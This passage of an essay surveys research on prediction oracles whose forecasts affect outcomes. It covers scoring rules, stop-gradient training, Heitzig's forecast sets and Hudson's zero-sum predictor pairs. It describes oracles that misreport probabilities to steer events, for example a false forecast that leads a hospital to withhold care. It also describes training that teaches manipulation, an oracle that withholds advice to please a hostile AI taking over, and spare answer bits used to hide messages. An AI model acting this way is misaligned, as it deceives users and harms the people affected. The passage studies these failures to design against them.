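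For three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error as small as the designer wants. Suppose three candidates compete for a seat, and the only self-consistent forecast gives A 60% and B and C 20% each. For every point by which B's announced chance exceeds C's, some voters switch to A, which raises A's true chance by a tenth of a point and lowers B's and C's equally. Under the squared-error score, the oracle does best by announcing about 61% for A, 24% for B and 15% for C, even though B and C each have a true chance of just under 20%. It misreports the chances of B and C because doing so makes a win for A more certain.

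Designers can't set the penalty for errors about B and C independently of the oracle's stake. Each possible forecast can be drawn as a point in a triangle, with a certain win for one candidate at each corner. The expected score for an honest forecast is the height of a surface above that point, and contour lines join forecasts with equal honest scores. When the oracle misreports along a contour, as it roughly does with B and C, the penalty is proportional to the steepness of the surface multiplied by how sharply the contour bends. When its report pushes the true probabilities uphill, the gain is proportional to the same steepness.

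A steeper rule therefore raises the penalty and the gain together. Only sharper bends in the contours would help, and no rule can have them everywhere. For a circle drawn in the middle of the triangle, every rule has a contour that passes around the circle and touches it. Where they touch, the contour bends no more sharply than the circle does. Oesterheld and colleagues build their proof on a stretch of contour near such a point, with a reaction function that moves the truth uphill as the report moves sideways. This sideways misreport is impossible for yes-or-no questions, because a single probability can move only up or down.

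The impossibility proof establishes only a small minimum error. With a slope of 0.25, the worst error must be at least about 0.003 on the scale used in the simulations, which is a fraction of a percentage point. The true minimum may be much larger, but nobody has shown how large.

The number of outcomes a low-bandwidth oracle forecasts matters more for its honesty than the number of bits in its answer. A yes-or-no probability in whole percentages allows 101 answers, while probabilities for three candidates in steps of ten points allow only 66. The exponential rule can keep the yes-or-no forecast close to honest, apart from rounding, but no rule offers the same guarantee for unrounded forecasts over three candidates. A user who wants that guarantee has to ask whether one particular candidate will win and do without separate odds for the other two.

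Coarse steps remove some small incentives to misreport. With a straight-line reaction and the squared-error score, the oracle chooses the permitted probability nearest to its ideal report. Suppose the reaction has a slope of 0.2 and the permitted probabilities are multiples of 10%. If the merger's self-consistent answer is 60%, the ideal report is about 63%, so the oracle announces 60%, which is honest. But if the self-consistent answer is 80%, the ideal report is 90%, so the oracle announces 90% although the true chance is then 82%.

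### Audits, paired outcomes and conditions

Another way to counter the temptation is to fine the oracle for misreporting. Chan adds audits to a model in which the true probability drifts towards the forecast, as in the merger example. The larger the misreport, the more likely an audit is to catch it. Suppose the expected fine is k times the squared distance between the report and the self-consistent answer p*. With slope a and the squared-error score, Chan's solution becomes

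best report = p* + a(2p* − 1) / (2 − 4a + 2k),

provided the denominator is positive and the result lies between 0 and 1. With no fine, this gives the 65% and 95% of the two mergers. Bringing the 95% down to 81% takes k = 7, a fine that rises seven times as steeply as the score's own penalty for inaccuracy. No finite fine brings it to exactly 80%. Close to the honest answer, the fine depends on the square of the misreport, so the temptation outweighs it. Chan proves this for every strictly proper rule, except when the honest answer is 0%, 50% or 100%.

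Chan also considers readers who react against extreme forecasts, such as supporters who stay at home when their candidate seems sure to win. In this model, honesty means reporting the probability that held before anyone heard the forecast. If that was 80%, announcing 80% reduces it to about 69%, so the report Chan counts as honest is not self-consistent. With these readers, the expert is tempted to understate likely events rather than overstate them. Which of the standard rules does best depends on how readers react, so a designer who doesn't know how they will react can't tell which rule is safest.

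Chan proposes paying the expert a flat fee and using audits to fine it for inaccurate reports. The fee doesn't depend on the outcome, so the expert has no stake in the event and gains only by avoiding fines. This could work for a human expert with a salary, but Chan acknowledges that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm. The audits also have to determine how far a report is from the truth, and an auditor who could do that reliably would have little need for the expert.

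Boeken and colleagues remove the stake without an auditor who knows the truth. They score only the inaccuracy, (p − q)², and leave out the unpredictability. A single outcome does not reveal q, but several outcomes that follow the same forecast give an estimate of the inaccuracy that is correct on average. For two outcomes, their formula multiplies the two errors.

Suppose the oracle announces 65% for two similar mergers whose votes are independent. If both succeed, the penalty is 0.35 × 0.35, or 0.1225. If both fail, it is 0.65 × 0.65, or 0.4225. If one succeeds and the other fails, it is 0.35 × (−0.65), or −0.2275, which is a bonus. When the true chance is 61.25%, the expected penalty is about 0.0014, the square of the 3.75-point error. Announcing 60% has an expected penalty of zero, the lowest possible, so the oracle does best with that answer. If there are other self-consistent answers,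 they also have an expected penalty of zero.

This looks like the most promising fix for questions about many similar events, but it can't help with one-off events such as an election or a bank run. The outcomes also have to be independent once the forecast is known. If the same rumour could stop both mergers, the two errors would tend to have the same sign, and the oracle could again gain by changing how events turn out.

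Boeken and colleagues also propose asking for conditional forecasts, which give a separate probability for each way people might react. In the epidemic example, where no single forecast could be correct, the oracle would assign many cases a probability of 1 without social distancing and 0 with it. Both forecasts stay correct whatever the authorities do after hearing them. This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the reaction named in the condition, and if no hidden factor influences both the reaction and the outcome.

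Even when a conditional forecast has a correct answer, ordinary scoring does not ensure that the oracle gives it, because only one of the conditions comes about. Suppose traffic is hard to predict on Route A and easy to predict on Route B. An oracle can falsely predict a terrible jam on Route A, so that everybody takes Route B, and then earn a good score for its accurate forecast there. Nobody tests the false forecast, because nobody takes Route A. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules fail in general, even when the correct conditional forecast does not depend on what the oracle announces. For forecasts conditional on the user's own choice, they propose a separate remedy, which rewards the oracle partly according to how well the user does.

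### Training that leaves out the effect

The case against accuracy scoring assumes that the AI maximises its expected score, including whatever it can gain by changing the outcome. A scoring rule determines which report would get the highest score, but whether the AI looks for that report depends on how its designers trained it.

Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, examine a common kind of training that does not look for it. After each outcome, the training program calculates how a slightly different forecast would have scored *given that same outcome*, and adjusts the system in that direction. It never asks how a different forecast would have changed the outcome. On average, the adjustment is proportional to

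(f(p) − p)g″(p).

This is the slope of the earlier expected score without the term f′(p)g′(p), which is influence multiplied by stake. This expression is zero only when f(p) = p, so any answer between 0 and 1 that training settles on must be self-consistent. Programmers call the instruction that blocks the f′(p)g′(p) term a stop-gradient.

An oracle repeatedly retrained on the first merger moves towards announcing 60%. If it starts by announcing 90%, the true chance becomes 67.5%. Retrained to announce 67.5%, it produces a true chance of 61.9%, and the next round produces 60.5%. A score-maximising oracle would announce 65% instead.

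This kind of training does not always reach a self-consistent answer, and any it does reach may be bad. The deluded oracle in Armstrong's 2019 simulation learned in much this way. It could settle on 4 but not on −2, where the outcome was far more predictable. Near −2, changing the prediction moved the average outcome twice as far, so any small error grew.

Treutlein and Hudson prefer an oracle trained with a stop-gradient to one that maximises its score, because the stop-gradient oracle reports what it believes and does not choose among self-consistent answers to suit a goal. They still think an oracle would be safest if it predicted only things it can't influence. They find a similar benefit in prediction markets, which publish a weighted average of many traders' forecasts. A trader with a small share of the weight has little influence on the outcome and therefore little reason to misreport,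 so the published forecast is close to self-consistent.

Other training methods restore the missing term. Some kinds of reinforcement learning try out various forecasts and strengthen whatever led to high scores, whether through accuracy or influence. Training several oracles and keeping the one that scores best on published forecasts can also reward influence, even if each was trained with a stop-gradient. The consequence-invariance requirement that Bengio and colleagues set for their predictor forbids both practices, so it is stricter than a stop-gradient alone. Under either safeguard, a system may still learn a different objective from the one its designers intended.

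Developers already train language models to forecast using reinforcement learning and proper scores. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes forecasting agents rewarded by the squared-error score, plus a small term for using the right format, on questions whose answers are already known. A new forecast can't change an old result, so this training doesn't reward the agents for influencing events. It would start to do so if a developer continued it on live questions and published the forecasts. The agents forecast each question on several dates, and the training maximises their total reward over those dates. On live questions, an early forecast could therefore increase the total by making the later ones easier.

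## Which self-consistent answer gets reported

Suppose the training works, and the oracle gives only answers that stay correct once people hear them. It may still have several to choose from. In the bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, if the newspaper announces a probability p, the true chance that its readers start a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so each of these forecasts proves correct if the paper prints it, and the oracle could honestly give any of them. But if it says 10%, the bank will probably survive, and if it says 90%, the bank will probably face a run. Because the facts about the bank and its depositors are consistent with all three chances, choosing a forecast also means choosing what will probably happen to the bank.

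Scoring the oracle for accuracy is a poor way to make that decision. The quadratic rule, which is twice the earlier squared-error score plus 1, gives a self-consistent forecast of p an expected score of p² + (1 − p)²:

| Announced chance of a run | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82 |
| 60% | 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 |
| 90% | 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 |

An oracle choosing among these three rejects 60% and is indifferent between a likely run and an unlikely one. A small change would break the tie. If the highest self-consistent answer were 92%, it would score 0.85, and the oracle would announce the run. (An oracle that was also free to misreport would announce 100%, which makes the true chance about 95% and scores 0.89.)

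No proper scoring rule can make 60% the best-scoring of the three. The expected score of a self-consistent forecast is the height of the graph of g, which curves upward, so a point between two others can't be higher than both. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for a yes-or-no question, the best-scoring self-consistent answer is always the lowest or the highest. The exponential rule, which keeps such forecasts close to honest, always favours the highest, here a 90% chance of a run. A designer could reverse the rule to favour the lowest, but would then have to decide for every question which outcome the oracle should make more likely.

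The oracle could instead pick whichever self-consistent answer is better for humanity. Rubi and Johannes point out that this brings back the problem of giving an AI the right goals, which people build oracles to avoid.

If training ignores the oracle's influence, the first forecast determines which self-consistent answer the oracle ends up reporting. If a repeatedly retrained oracle begins by announcing 55%, the true chance is 53.8%, and later forecasts keep falling until they reach 10%. If it begins at 65%, the true chance is 66%, and the forecasts climb to 90%. Whoever sets the first forecast can therefore decide whether the bank is likely to survive, even though the oracle isn't pursuing any goal.

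Counterfactual oracles can face the same choice if there are two of them. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody read its own forecast but people still read the other's. If two oracles both forecast a 90% chance of a bank run, hiding one forecast still lets people read the other, so 90% is still correct. The same is true if both forecast 10%.

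A forecast that makes itself come true is not always harmful. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about how quickly computer chips were improving and became a timetable for the whole industry. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every firm expected to fall behind if it didn't keep to the timetable. Perhaps firms would have kept to a slightly slower timetable just as faithfully. The strength of such effects elsewhere is less clear. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) describes how a prediction market's price could raise the odds of the outcome it forecasts, but leaves open how large the effect is.

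### When only an extreme answer is right

Armstrong's "perverse donor" example shows the opposite problem. The donor, who could give up to £2,000,000, has written a charity a cheque for £1,000,000. Before handing it over, he asks the charity to predict his gift, then replaces the cheque with one for £1 less than the prediction. The only correct prediction is £0. If he adds £1 instead, the only correct prediction is £2,000,000.

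Only one answer is self-consistent here, but it doesn't depend on how much the donor originally meant to give. It would be the same if he adjusted the cheque by a penny instead of a pound. An oracle retrained on a series of donors who subtract £1 would lower its prediction by £1 each time, until the charity received nothing.

Asking for less precision doesn't help. If a prediction counts as correct when it is within £1, any amount from £0 to £2,000,000 would be correct, and somebody again has to choose which one to report.

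Real donors seldom behave like this. A more plausible danger is a forecast that suggests a new course of action. Armstrong imagines the owner of a company that normally makes $100,000 a year. If an AI forecasts a profit of zero, the owner may assume a disaster is coming and close the company, which makes the forecast correct. If it forecasts $10 million, the owner may cancel every project except one huge gamble, because nothing else could earn that much. If the gamble is good enough, that forecast is also correct on average.

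### A taste for predictable worlds

An oracle that chooses among self-consistent answers by expected score chooses the one with the most predictable outcome. Rubi and Johannes worry that the most predictable worlds may be ones in which everybody is dead or under a hostile AI's control, because human life is fairly chaotic. Whether a trained system would look for predictable worlds depends on how it learns. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this on small learning programs.

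In one test, a program had to predict two random numbers at every step. Both averaged zero, so the best prediction for each was zero. But if the program predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stopped varying at the next step and became easy to predict. The program could therefore score better later by scoring worse now. Ordinary training, which corrects each prediction using that prediction's own error, almost never produced this behavior.

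Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, in which they trained many copies of the program in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, slightly changing the new copies' training settings. They still judged the programs only on accuracy, but large populations often learned to make the bad prediction that simplified the next step.

An outer loop was not always necessary. In another test, a program that was supposed to care only about its current reward could give up half a point now to gain a whole point at the next step. Q-learning, a standard training method, produced programs that kept making this sacrifice 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Such a program usually repeated its previous move, so it tended to make a new sacrifice just as the reward for the previous one arrived, and it learned to associate the two. Designers who specify an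 episodic reward may still get an oracle that acts as if later rewards mattered.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where seeing an article made readers more interested in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw visited less often. Copying the most accurate recommendation programs improved accuracy faster, but it also changed readers' interests more and changed the audience faster. The audience usually shrank to a single type of reader. The extra change appeared only in programs more than 60% accurate, which suggests that a learner needs some skill before it can exploit its influence.

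One attempt to prevent this involved moving each program to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that it could not benefit from its own earlier influence. This largely worked in the two simple tests but not on the news site.

Later work has tried to separate harmful from harmless influence. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) notes that Krueger and colleagues did not distinguish the parts of the world an AI should leave alone from those it can safely change. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) measures how recommendation programs change the preferences of simulated users, and penalises changes that look unsafe. With real users, researchers would have to estimate preferences from a model of how people change, and mistakes in the model would distort both training and testing.

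All these experiments used small programs or simulated people. They show that a bias toward predictable outcomes can appear when developers change the training method without changing the score, but they do not show how often it appears in large models.

### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig would take the choice away from the oracle by having it report a set of probabilities that a rule fixes in advance. For the founder who asks about her startup's chances, 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate if announced. The 80% is unstable, because a slightly different forecast would make the chance drift towards 10% or 90%.

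Requiring only that the true chance lie in the reported set once people have heard it is too weak, since the full range from 0% to 100% always passes. This requirement also fails to single out a smallest set, because the set containing only 10% and the set containing only 90% both pass and don't overlap.

Heitzig therefore asks for more. A reader who hears "10% to 90%" may settle on part of it, such as 90%, and act as though that were the whole answer. Write f(C) for the true chance after people hear the set C. Then C is strongly self-consistent if

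C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

In words, any narrower reading C′ of the answer leads to a chance in the set, and every chance in the set results from some reading. The empty set counts as a reading and represents the oracle declining to answer, so every strongly self-consistent set contains the chance that would hold with no forecast.

A smallest such set always exists. Write F(C) for the right-hand side of the definition. Enlarging C adds readings and removes none, so F(C) can only grow. The proof then has three steps:

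- Take every set C that contains all of F(C). The full range from 0% to 100% is one of them. Let M be the part that they all share.
- Any reading of M is also a reading of each of these sets, so the resulting chance lies in all of them, and therefore in M. This means that M contains F(M).
- Since F can't shrink when its input grows, F(M) contains F(F(M)). So F(M) is also one of the sets in the first step, and it must contain M.

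M and F(M) contain each other, so they are equal, and M is strongly self-consistent. Any other strongly self-consistent set was among the sets in the first step, so it contains M. This is a case of the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which does not require people to react smoothly. Even the epidemic question, which has no self-consistent single forecast, gets the set containing just 0% and 100% as its answer, as long as the authorities respond to that answer by either imposing distancing or not.

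The oracle can find the smallest set by starting with the chance if it says nothing, then repeatedly adding the chances that would follow from announcing the set so far. If nobody reacts to forecasts, the set contains only one number. If the oracle must report an unbroken range, and people react in a fairly simple way, the range runs from the no-forecast chance to the self-consistent answer that repeated retraining would reach from there. For example, if the merger whose self-consistent answer was 60% would have a 50% chance with no forecast, the oracle reports "50% to 60%". Shareholders can also see from this range how much a forecast could matter.

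The founder reacts in a more complicated way. Heitzig assumes that the startup has a 40% chance if the oracle says nothing, and that a wide range unsettles the founder and pulls the chance back towards 40%. The smallest set then covers about 10% to 26%, with a few scattered values up to 40%. It contains the self-consistent 10% but not 80% or 90%, because the calculation starts at 40%, below the precarious 80%, and moves down from there, so the founder would never learn that her startup could have had a 90% chance.

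Heitzig's alternative is the smallest strongly self-consistent set that includes the no-forecast chance and every self-consistent single answer. This even-handed answer is 10% to 90%. If she hears it, her actual chance is about 41%, so the answer is correct, but it doesn't help her much in deciding whether to leave her job. It also leaves the choice of forecast to her instead of the oracle, because 90% would come true if everyone settled on it. The definition does not cover what happens if she settles on 90% and her investors on 10%.

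Neither version leaves the oracle a choice, but the designers have to choose between them, and in this example their choice determines whether the founder hears about success. Heitzig calls this a real modelling decision and leaves open which version is better.

Sets also need more bandwidth. A range with whole-percentage endpoints has 5,151 possible values, which takes 12.3 bits, compared with 6.7 bits for a single whole percentage. A set with scattered values, like the founder's smallest one, could be any of 2^101 combinations, which takes 101 bits. An oracle that follows the rule exactly can't choose what the extra bits contain, because only one answer is correct, but an oracle that doesn't follow it exactly could use them to send a message.

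It is difficult to check whether the oracle follows the rule. The rule depends on how people would react to many possible answers, but they hear only one, so only one of those predictions can be compared with an outcome. Suppose the bank in the first example would have a 59% chance of a run if no forecast were published, and the oracle must report a range. It should say "10% to 59%". If it wrongly estimated that chance at 61%, it would say "61% to 90%". The designers could check the no-forecast chance by occasionally withholding the answer, as the counterfactual design does. To check the other reactions, they would have to publish answers that the rule rejects.

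Heitzig's design reduces the system's incentive to distort these predictions. One network predicts reactions and is scored only on accuracy, while a separate search uses its predictions to find the set. As long as no training signal passes back through the search, training doesn't reward the network for steering the search towards a particular answer. An accidental error of two percentage points would still have the same effect on the bank.

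### Written rules for breaking ties

Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to people, who write rules in advance for the program that publishes the Scientist AI predictor's forecasts. If several forecasts would each come true if published, the program must choose among them by explicit criteria that auditors can inspect. These could include how well calibrated the predictor is on its existing data, how close a forecast is to being self-consistent, or which forecast has the lowest predicted chance of a specified harm. In the bank example, the harm criterion would select the 10% forecast.

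This seems better than choosing by expected score, because the people responsible can explain and defend the choice. But they have to agree on what counts as harm. Most people would rather avoid a bank run. However, if a candidate could be forecast at 35% or 65%, and whichever was reported would come true, each party would regard the other's victory as the harm. No technical criterion can settle that disagreement.

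The order of the criteria can matter a great deal. When no forecast is self-consistent, Bengio and colleagues would let the program publish one that comes as close as possible. Suppose the program can publish only whole percentages in the epidemic example, where only a forecast above 50% triggers distancing. The closest forecast is 50%, which is wrong by 50 points because the authorities do nothing and the epidemic follows. A forecast of 51% would be wrong by 51 points, only one more, but it would prevent the epidemic. A program that chose only by closeness would publish 50%. If it put avoiding harm first, it would publish 51% or more.

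Auditors can confirm that the program followed its criteria, but they can't directly check the predictions those criteria rely on, since most of these concern forecasts that nobody published. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes, and adding the results to the training data. This could show whether the predictor can model such effects in general, but not how this bank's depositors would have reacted to a different number.

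Heitzig proposes his smallest set as a criterion for the program, which would still have to publish one forecast from the set. Sets may be more useful for filtering out dangerous answers. If a filter blocks any answer with more than a 5% chance of causing harm, and the predicted chance is 1% to 20%, a single number from that range could fall on either side of the limit. Given the whole range, the filter could block the answer because the upper end exceeds 5%, or refer it to a person.

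### What a short list changes

An allowed list restricts which self-consistent answers the oracle can give. If the newspaper leaves 60% and 90% off the list, 10% is the only one of the three that remains, so the people who wrote the list have chosen among them. But the oracle then can't report that a run is coming if the bank is insolvent and will face one whatever the paper prints, and a reader who knows how short the list is will learn little from hearing 10%.

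Shortening the list by rounding has a less obvious effect. Suppose an answer counts as correct if the true chance, rounded to the nearest allowed answer, matches it. For the bank, the formula gives:

| Allowed answers | Number allowed | Number that come true |
|---|---|---|
| Whole percentages | 101 | 9 |
| Multiples of 10% | 11 | 8 |
| Multiples of 20% | 6 | 6 |

Rounding removes 95 answers, only three of which would have come true. The oracle can give any of the six remaining answers, from 0% to 100%, and be right, so checking its forecasts against events would not reveal how it chose among them. The same problem arises with the perverse donor. If the charity must predict in steps of £100,000, all 21 possible predictions are correct to the nearest step.

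If more than one self-consistent answer remains on the list, something still has to choose among them, and even with a short list that could be the oracle. But a short list makes a written rule for choosing easier to supervise. With 11 allowed answers, the predictor can predict what would follow from publishing each one, and a reviewer can read all 11 predictions before the program publishes anything. If answers are ranges with endpoints in steps of 10%, there are 66 predictions to read. The reviewer can't verify the predictions about unpublished answers, but can see which predicted outcomes the rule passed over.

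## Whether an oracle can advise on a decision without steering it

People often want help choosing between actions, such as which research project to fund. Such advice is harder to score than a forecast, because the funder sees what the chosen project achieved but not what the others would have achieved with the same money. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the project the oracle picks and another drawn at random from the list of candidates. Judges later compare the two by a standard that can be entirely subjective, and the oracle's reward is how much better its project did.

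The random project gives the judges something to compare with. It also cancels out luck that affects every project, such as a good year for the whole field. Including it hardly changes what the oracle recommends, because the random project's expected rating is nearly the same whichever project the oracle names. The oracle therefore names the project it expects the judges to rate highest.

*Contest* gives a later version, for choosing among a million AI safety projects, in which the oracle earns its reward if the judges prefer its team to the random one after a year, by any margin. Ignoring the size of the margin can change the oracle's advice. Suppose most projects would get a rating of 5 out of 100, one is sure to get 10, and another has a 20% chance of getting 100 and otherwise gets 0. If the reward depends on the margin, the oracle names the gamble, which has an expected rating of 20.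 If the oracle only has to win, it names the project that is sure to get 10, because that project beats almost every rival, while the gamble would win only a fifth of the time.

Both versions leave the difficult part to the judges. After one year, a project with impressive early results may look better than one whose benefits take ten years to appear. Judges who know which project the oracle named may favour it. Staff and donors may favour it too, and their support could help it succeed. An oracle rewarded according to the margin between the projects also gains by naming one that would hold back the other, for example by hiring away the other's best researchers.

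### An adviser with a stake in the result

Dai entered a more general scheme in Armstrong's contest. People write a list of possible actions, the oracle picks the one with the best consequences, and the people carry it out. Some time later, judges reward the oracle according to how good they think the consequences were.

The commenter cousin_it raised an objection in the *Contest* thread. Suppose a hostile AI is about to take power, and one of the listed actions would stop it. If the hostile AI would give the oracle the highest possible reward after taking over, the oracle maximizes its reward by recommending a different action.

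Vetting the list doesn't prevent this, because every action on it may be harmless in itself and the harm comes from not taking the one that was needed. If one action out of five would stop the takeover, a random choice would miss it 80% of the time, while this oracle would always miss it. A short list therefore limits how much worse than chance the advice can be, but people consult an oracle to do much better than chance.

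The objection holds only if the oracle expects the hostile AI to reward it, and that AI wins before the judges have settled the reward. Giving the reward would be easy for the hostile AI, which would only have to enter a number. Judges could reduce the danger by settling the reward within a week, but they would then be rewarding the oracle for only a week's consequences.

An oracle rewarded for the results of its advice always has some reason to care who judges those results. The obvious alternative is to ask it only to forecast each action's consequences, reward it for accuracy, and let the user choose.

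### The forecast that nobody tests

Rewarding the oracle for accuracy gives it a different reason to steer the decision. Othman and Sandholm (2010) showed this with an example that Hudson retells in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2025). A user can take action A, which has a 50% chance of success, or action B, which has a 25% chance. The user takes whichever action has the better forecast, and the oracle receives the logarithmic score for its forecast of that action.

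| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | User takes | True chance of success | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | A | 50% | −0.69 |
| 20% | 25% | B | 25% | −0.56 |

In the first row, the oracle answers honestly. Its expected score is log 0.5, or −0.69, because the result of A is as unpredictable as a coin toss. In the second row, the oracle falsely gives A a 20% chance of success, so the user takes B. The oracle forecasts B accurately, and its expected score rises to 0.25 log 0.25 + 0.75 log 0.75, or −0.56, because B's result is more predictable. The user's chance of success has halved, and nobody will find out that the forecast for A was false, because the user never tries A.

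A steeper penalty for inaccuracy can keep a misreport about a single yes-or-no event small, but it doesn't help here because the lie goes unpenalized, like the false forecast of a traffic jam in the earlier route example.

Othman and Sandholm proved that all symmetric scoring rules, including the logarithmic score, have this problem. If the user always takes the action with the best forecast, no symmetric rule can ensure that a single oracle's advice leads to the best action. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so swapping the labels "success" and "failure" would leave the scores unchanged.

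For two outcomes, the graph of g, the expected score of an honest forecast, shows why. The graph curves upward and is symmetric about 50%, so its lowest point is there. Between 0% and 50%, the oracle's expected score falls as the chance of success rises. If both actions' chances are in this range, the oracle expects a higher score when the user takes the action less likely to succeed, but the user wants the more likely one.

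An asymmetric rule can fix this for a yes-or-no question. Under the score 2pF − p², an honest forecast of p earns p² on average, so the oracle expects 0.25 if the user takes A and about 0.06 if the user takes B. But the designer has to specify that success is the good outcome. With many outcomes, the designer has to specify how good each one is, and Hudson values symmetric rules because they don't require this.

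The result can be much worse than a halved chance of success. In Hudson's hospital example, one type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. If the oracle reports both risks honestly, the hospital provides the care and the oracle's expected logarithmic score is −0.50. If the oracle claims that extra care would raise the risk above 90%, the hospital withholds it, and the accurate 90% forecast has a better expected score of −0.33. Most of the patients then die, as the oracle forecast, so it appears well calibrated in the hospital's records.

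### Taking every action some of the time

A user can test every forecast by taking each action occasionally. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), Chen, Kash and colleagues have the user choose an action at random, with probabilities that may depend heavily on the forecasts. The user then divides the oracle's score by the probability of choosing that action.

Suppose the user takes the better-looking action 99% of the time and the other action 1% of the time. The oracle is scored on the rarer action only 1% of the time, but that score is multiplied by 100, so it counts in full on average. The common action's forecast also counts in full. The oracle's expected score is therefore the sum of its ordinary expected scores for both forecasts, whichever action it makes look better. In the example, an honest oracle expects −0.69 − 0.56, or about −1.26. Reporting A's chance as 20% lowers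 the first term to −0.92 and the total to −1.48.

Chen and colleagues prove that honesty about every action can be the oracle's strictly best strategy only if every action has some chance of being taken. Making bad actions rarer makes the payments larger. If an ordinary score could cost the user up to $1,000 and the budget is $100,000, each action needs at least a 1% chance. With five actions, the user can take the best-looking one 96% of the time. With more than 100 actions, no set of probabilities fits the budget, because the minimum chances add up to more than 100%.

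The user also has to keep the promise. In Chen and colleagues' example, a manager choosing between two software developers would sometimes have to hire the one who looked worse, which they call "simply not credible behavior". The promise is even harder to believe when the bad option would be a disaster, and if the oracle doesn't believe it, the oracle can go back to steering. Hudson also points out that, for a trained AI, the amount of training data needed grows without limit as the probabilities shrink.

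Armstrong's version of the funding scheme for a counterfactual oracle also depends on random choice. After an erasure, the funders draw two teams at random from the million and compare them. The team that the oracle named will be in the draw only about twice in a million erasures, or about once in 50 million questions if 1% of answers are erased.

The user doesn't need to choose at random if they can check every forecast without acting on it. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists workarounds that include scoring forecasts on proxy outcomes or on outcomes known before the decision. A funder choosing among five projects could run a one-week trial of each and score forecasts of the trials, though the project with the best trial may not be the best one.

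### Paying the adviser in shares

Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* returns to paying the expert by results and works out how much the user can learn that way. The expert recommends an action, the user takes it, and the better the outcome is for the user, the more the expert is paid. In the simplest case, the expert gets a fixed share of the user's project and so wants the project to be as valuable as possible.

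Selling the shares at rising prices also reveals how good the expert thinks the recommended action is. Suppose each share pays $1 if the action succeeds, and the first costs 1 cent, the second 2 cents, and so on up to 100 cents. An expert who recommends A, with its 50% chance of success, values each share at 50 cents. It buys 50 shares for $12.75 and expects them to pay $25, a profit of $12.25. If it recommended B, it would buy 25 shares and expect a profit of $3. It therefore recommends A, and the user can infer the 50% chance from the number of shares it bought.

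This suits a short list because the answer is only an action and one number. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a user can't strictly reward the expert for saying more about the results of its advice without also giving it a reason to advise badly. For example, the expert gains nothing by revealing whether an expected profit of $5 million is certain or an even chance of $10 million or nothing.

An expert paid for the accuracy of a full forecast under the quadratic score can earn more by recommending a bad action. If the best action could lead to any of four outcomes with equal probability, the expert earns 0.25 for an honest forecast. If another action is certain to lead to a bad outcome, the expert earns 1 for an honest forecast and therefore recommends that action.

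A user who wants the full forecast can get it from a second oracle. Once the user has committed to the first oracle's recommendation, the second forecasts what will happen and receives an ordinary accuracy score. It can't change the choice of action, though its forecast may still affect how the action turns out.

The user can rate the one outcome that occurs instead of writing down a complete set of values in advance. But the adviser then has a stake in the rating, so cousin_it's objection applies again. Hudson similarly points out that the method can fail if the outcome changes what the user values or the user's ability to report it. Oesterheld and Conitzer also warn against letting any of several experts bet against the project, because that expert would profit from bad advice.

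### Two predictors whose scores cancel

Hudson's own solution, first posted in December 2024, keeps the symmetric scoring rule and adds a second predictor. Both forecast the result of every action. After the user acts, each receives its own accuracy score minus the other's, so the two payments always add up to zero. (With more predictors, each receives its score minus the average of the others'.)

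A predictor now gains nothing by steering the user towards a predictable action, because this makes forecasting easier for both predictors and the improvement cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. A predictor can get ahead only by being more accurate than its rival about the action the user takes.

The user also needs a rule for disagreements. In Hudson's main version, the user believes the more favourable forecast for each action and takes the action that then looks best. With the earlier A and B, the expected payments are:

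| Predictor 1 on A and B | Predictor 2 on A and B | User takes | Predictor 1 | Predictor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25% | 50%, 25% | A | 0 | 0 |
| 20%, 25% | 50%, 25% | A | −0.22 | +0.22 |
| 20%, 25% | 20%, 25% | B | 0 | 0 |
| 50%, 25% | 50%, 90% | B | +1.19 | −1.19 |

In the second row, predictor 1 understates A's prospects, but the user believes predictor 2 and takes A anyway, so predictor 1 is penalized for its error. In the third row, both predictors understate A's prospects and steer the user to B, but either could gain 0.22 by switching to the truth. In the last row, predictor 2 overstates B's prospects, and predictor 1 gains by letting the user test the exaggeration. Hudson proves that when all the predictors know the true probabilities, the user takes the best action and the predictors are honest about it in every equilibrium, meaning whenever no predictor can gain by changing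 only its own forecasts.

The proof gives weaker protection for forecasts of the other actions. A predictor may neither gain nor lose by lying about an action that the user won't take. A very large lie is risky, because the rival could make the action look attractive enough for the user to take it, which would expose the lie. The user can get strict honesty about more actions by choosing at random among only those that would be acceptable anyway. Chen and colleagues' method, by contrast, requires some chance of taking even a catastrophic action.

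Hudson also proves that any symmetric rule that achieves this result must have this zero-sum form, so designers are unlikely to choose such a rule by accident.

Forecasting every action on a long list would take far too many bits. The user can instead split the list in half, ask the predictors to forecast the result of choosing from each half, keep the better half, and repeat. With 1,000 actions, this takes about ten rounds. Hudson shows that one comparison is enough if another oracle first predicts which action the user will end up choosing. The two predictors then compare that action with all the rest together. If they forecast a single yes-or-no outcome in whole percentages, the whole exchange takes about 37 bits, including 10 to identify the action among the 1,000.

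The actions also have to be specific. If a diner asks only about restaurants, the choice of dish is still open, and a forecast that the meal will be disappointing could lead them to order a cheaper one.

### A test with eight actions

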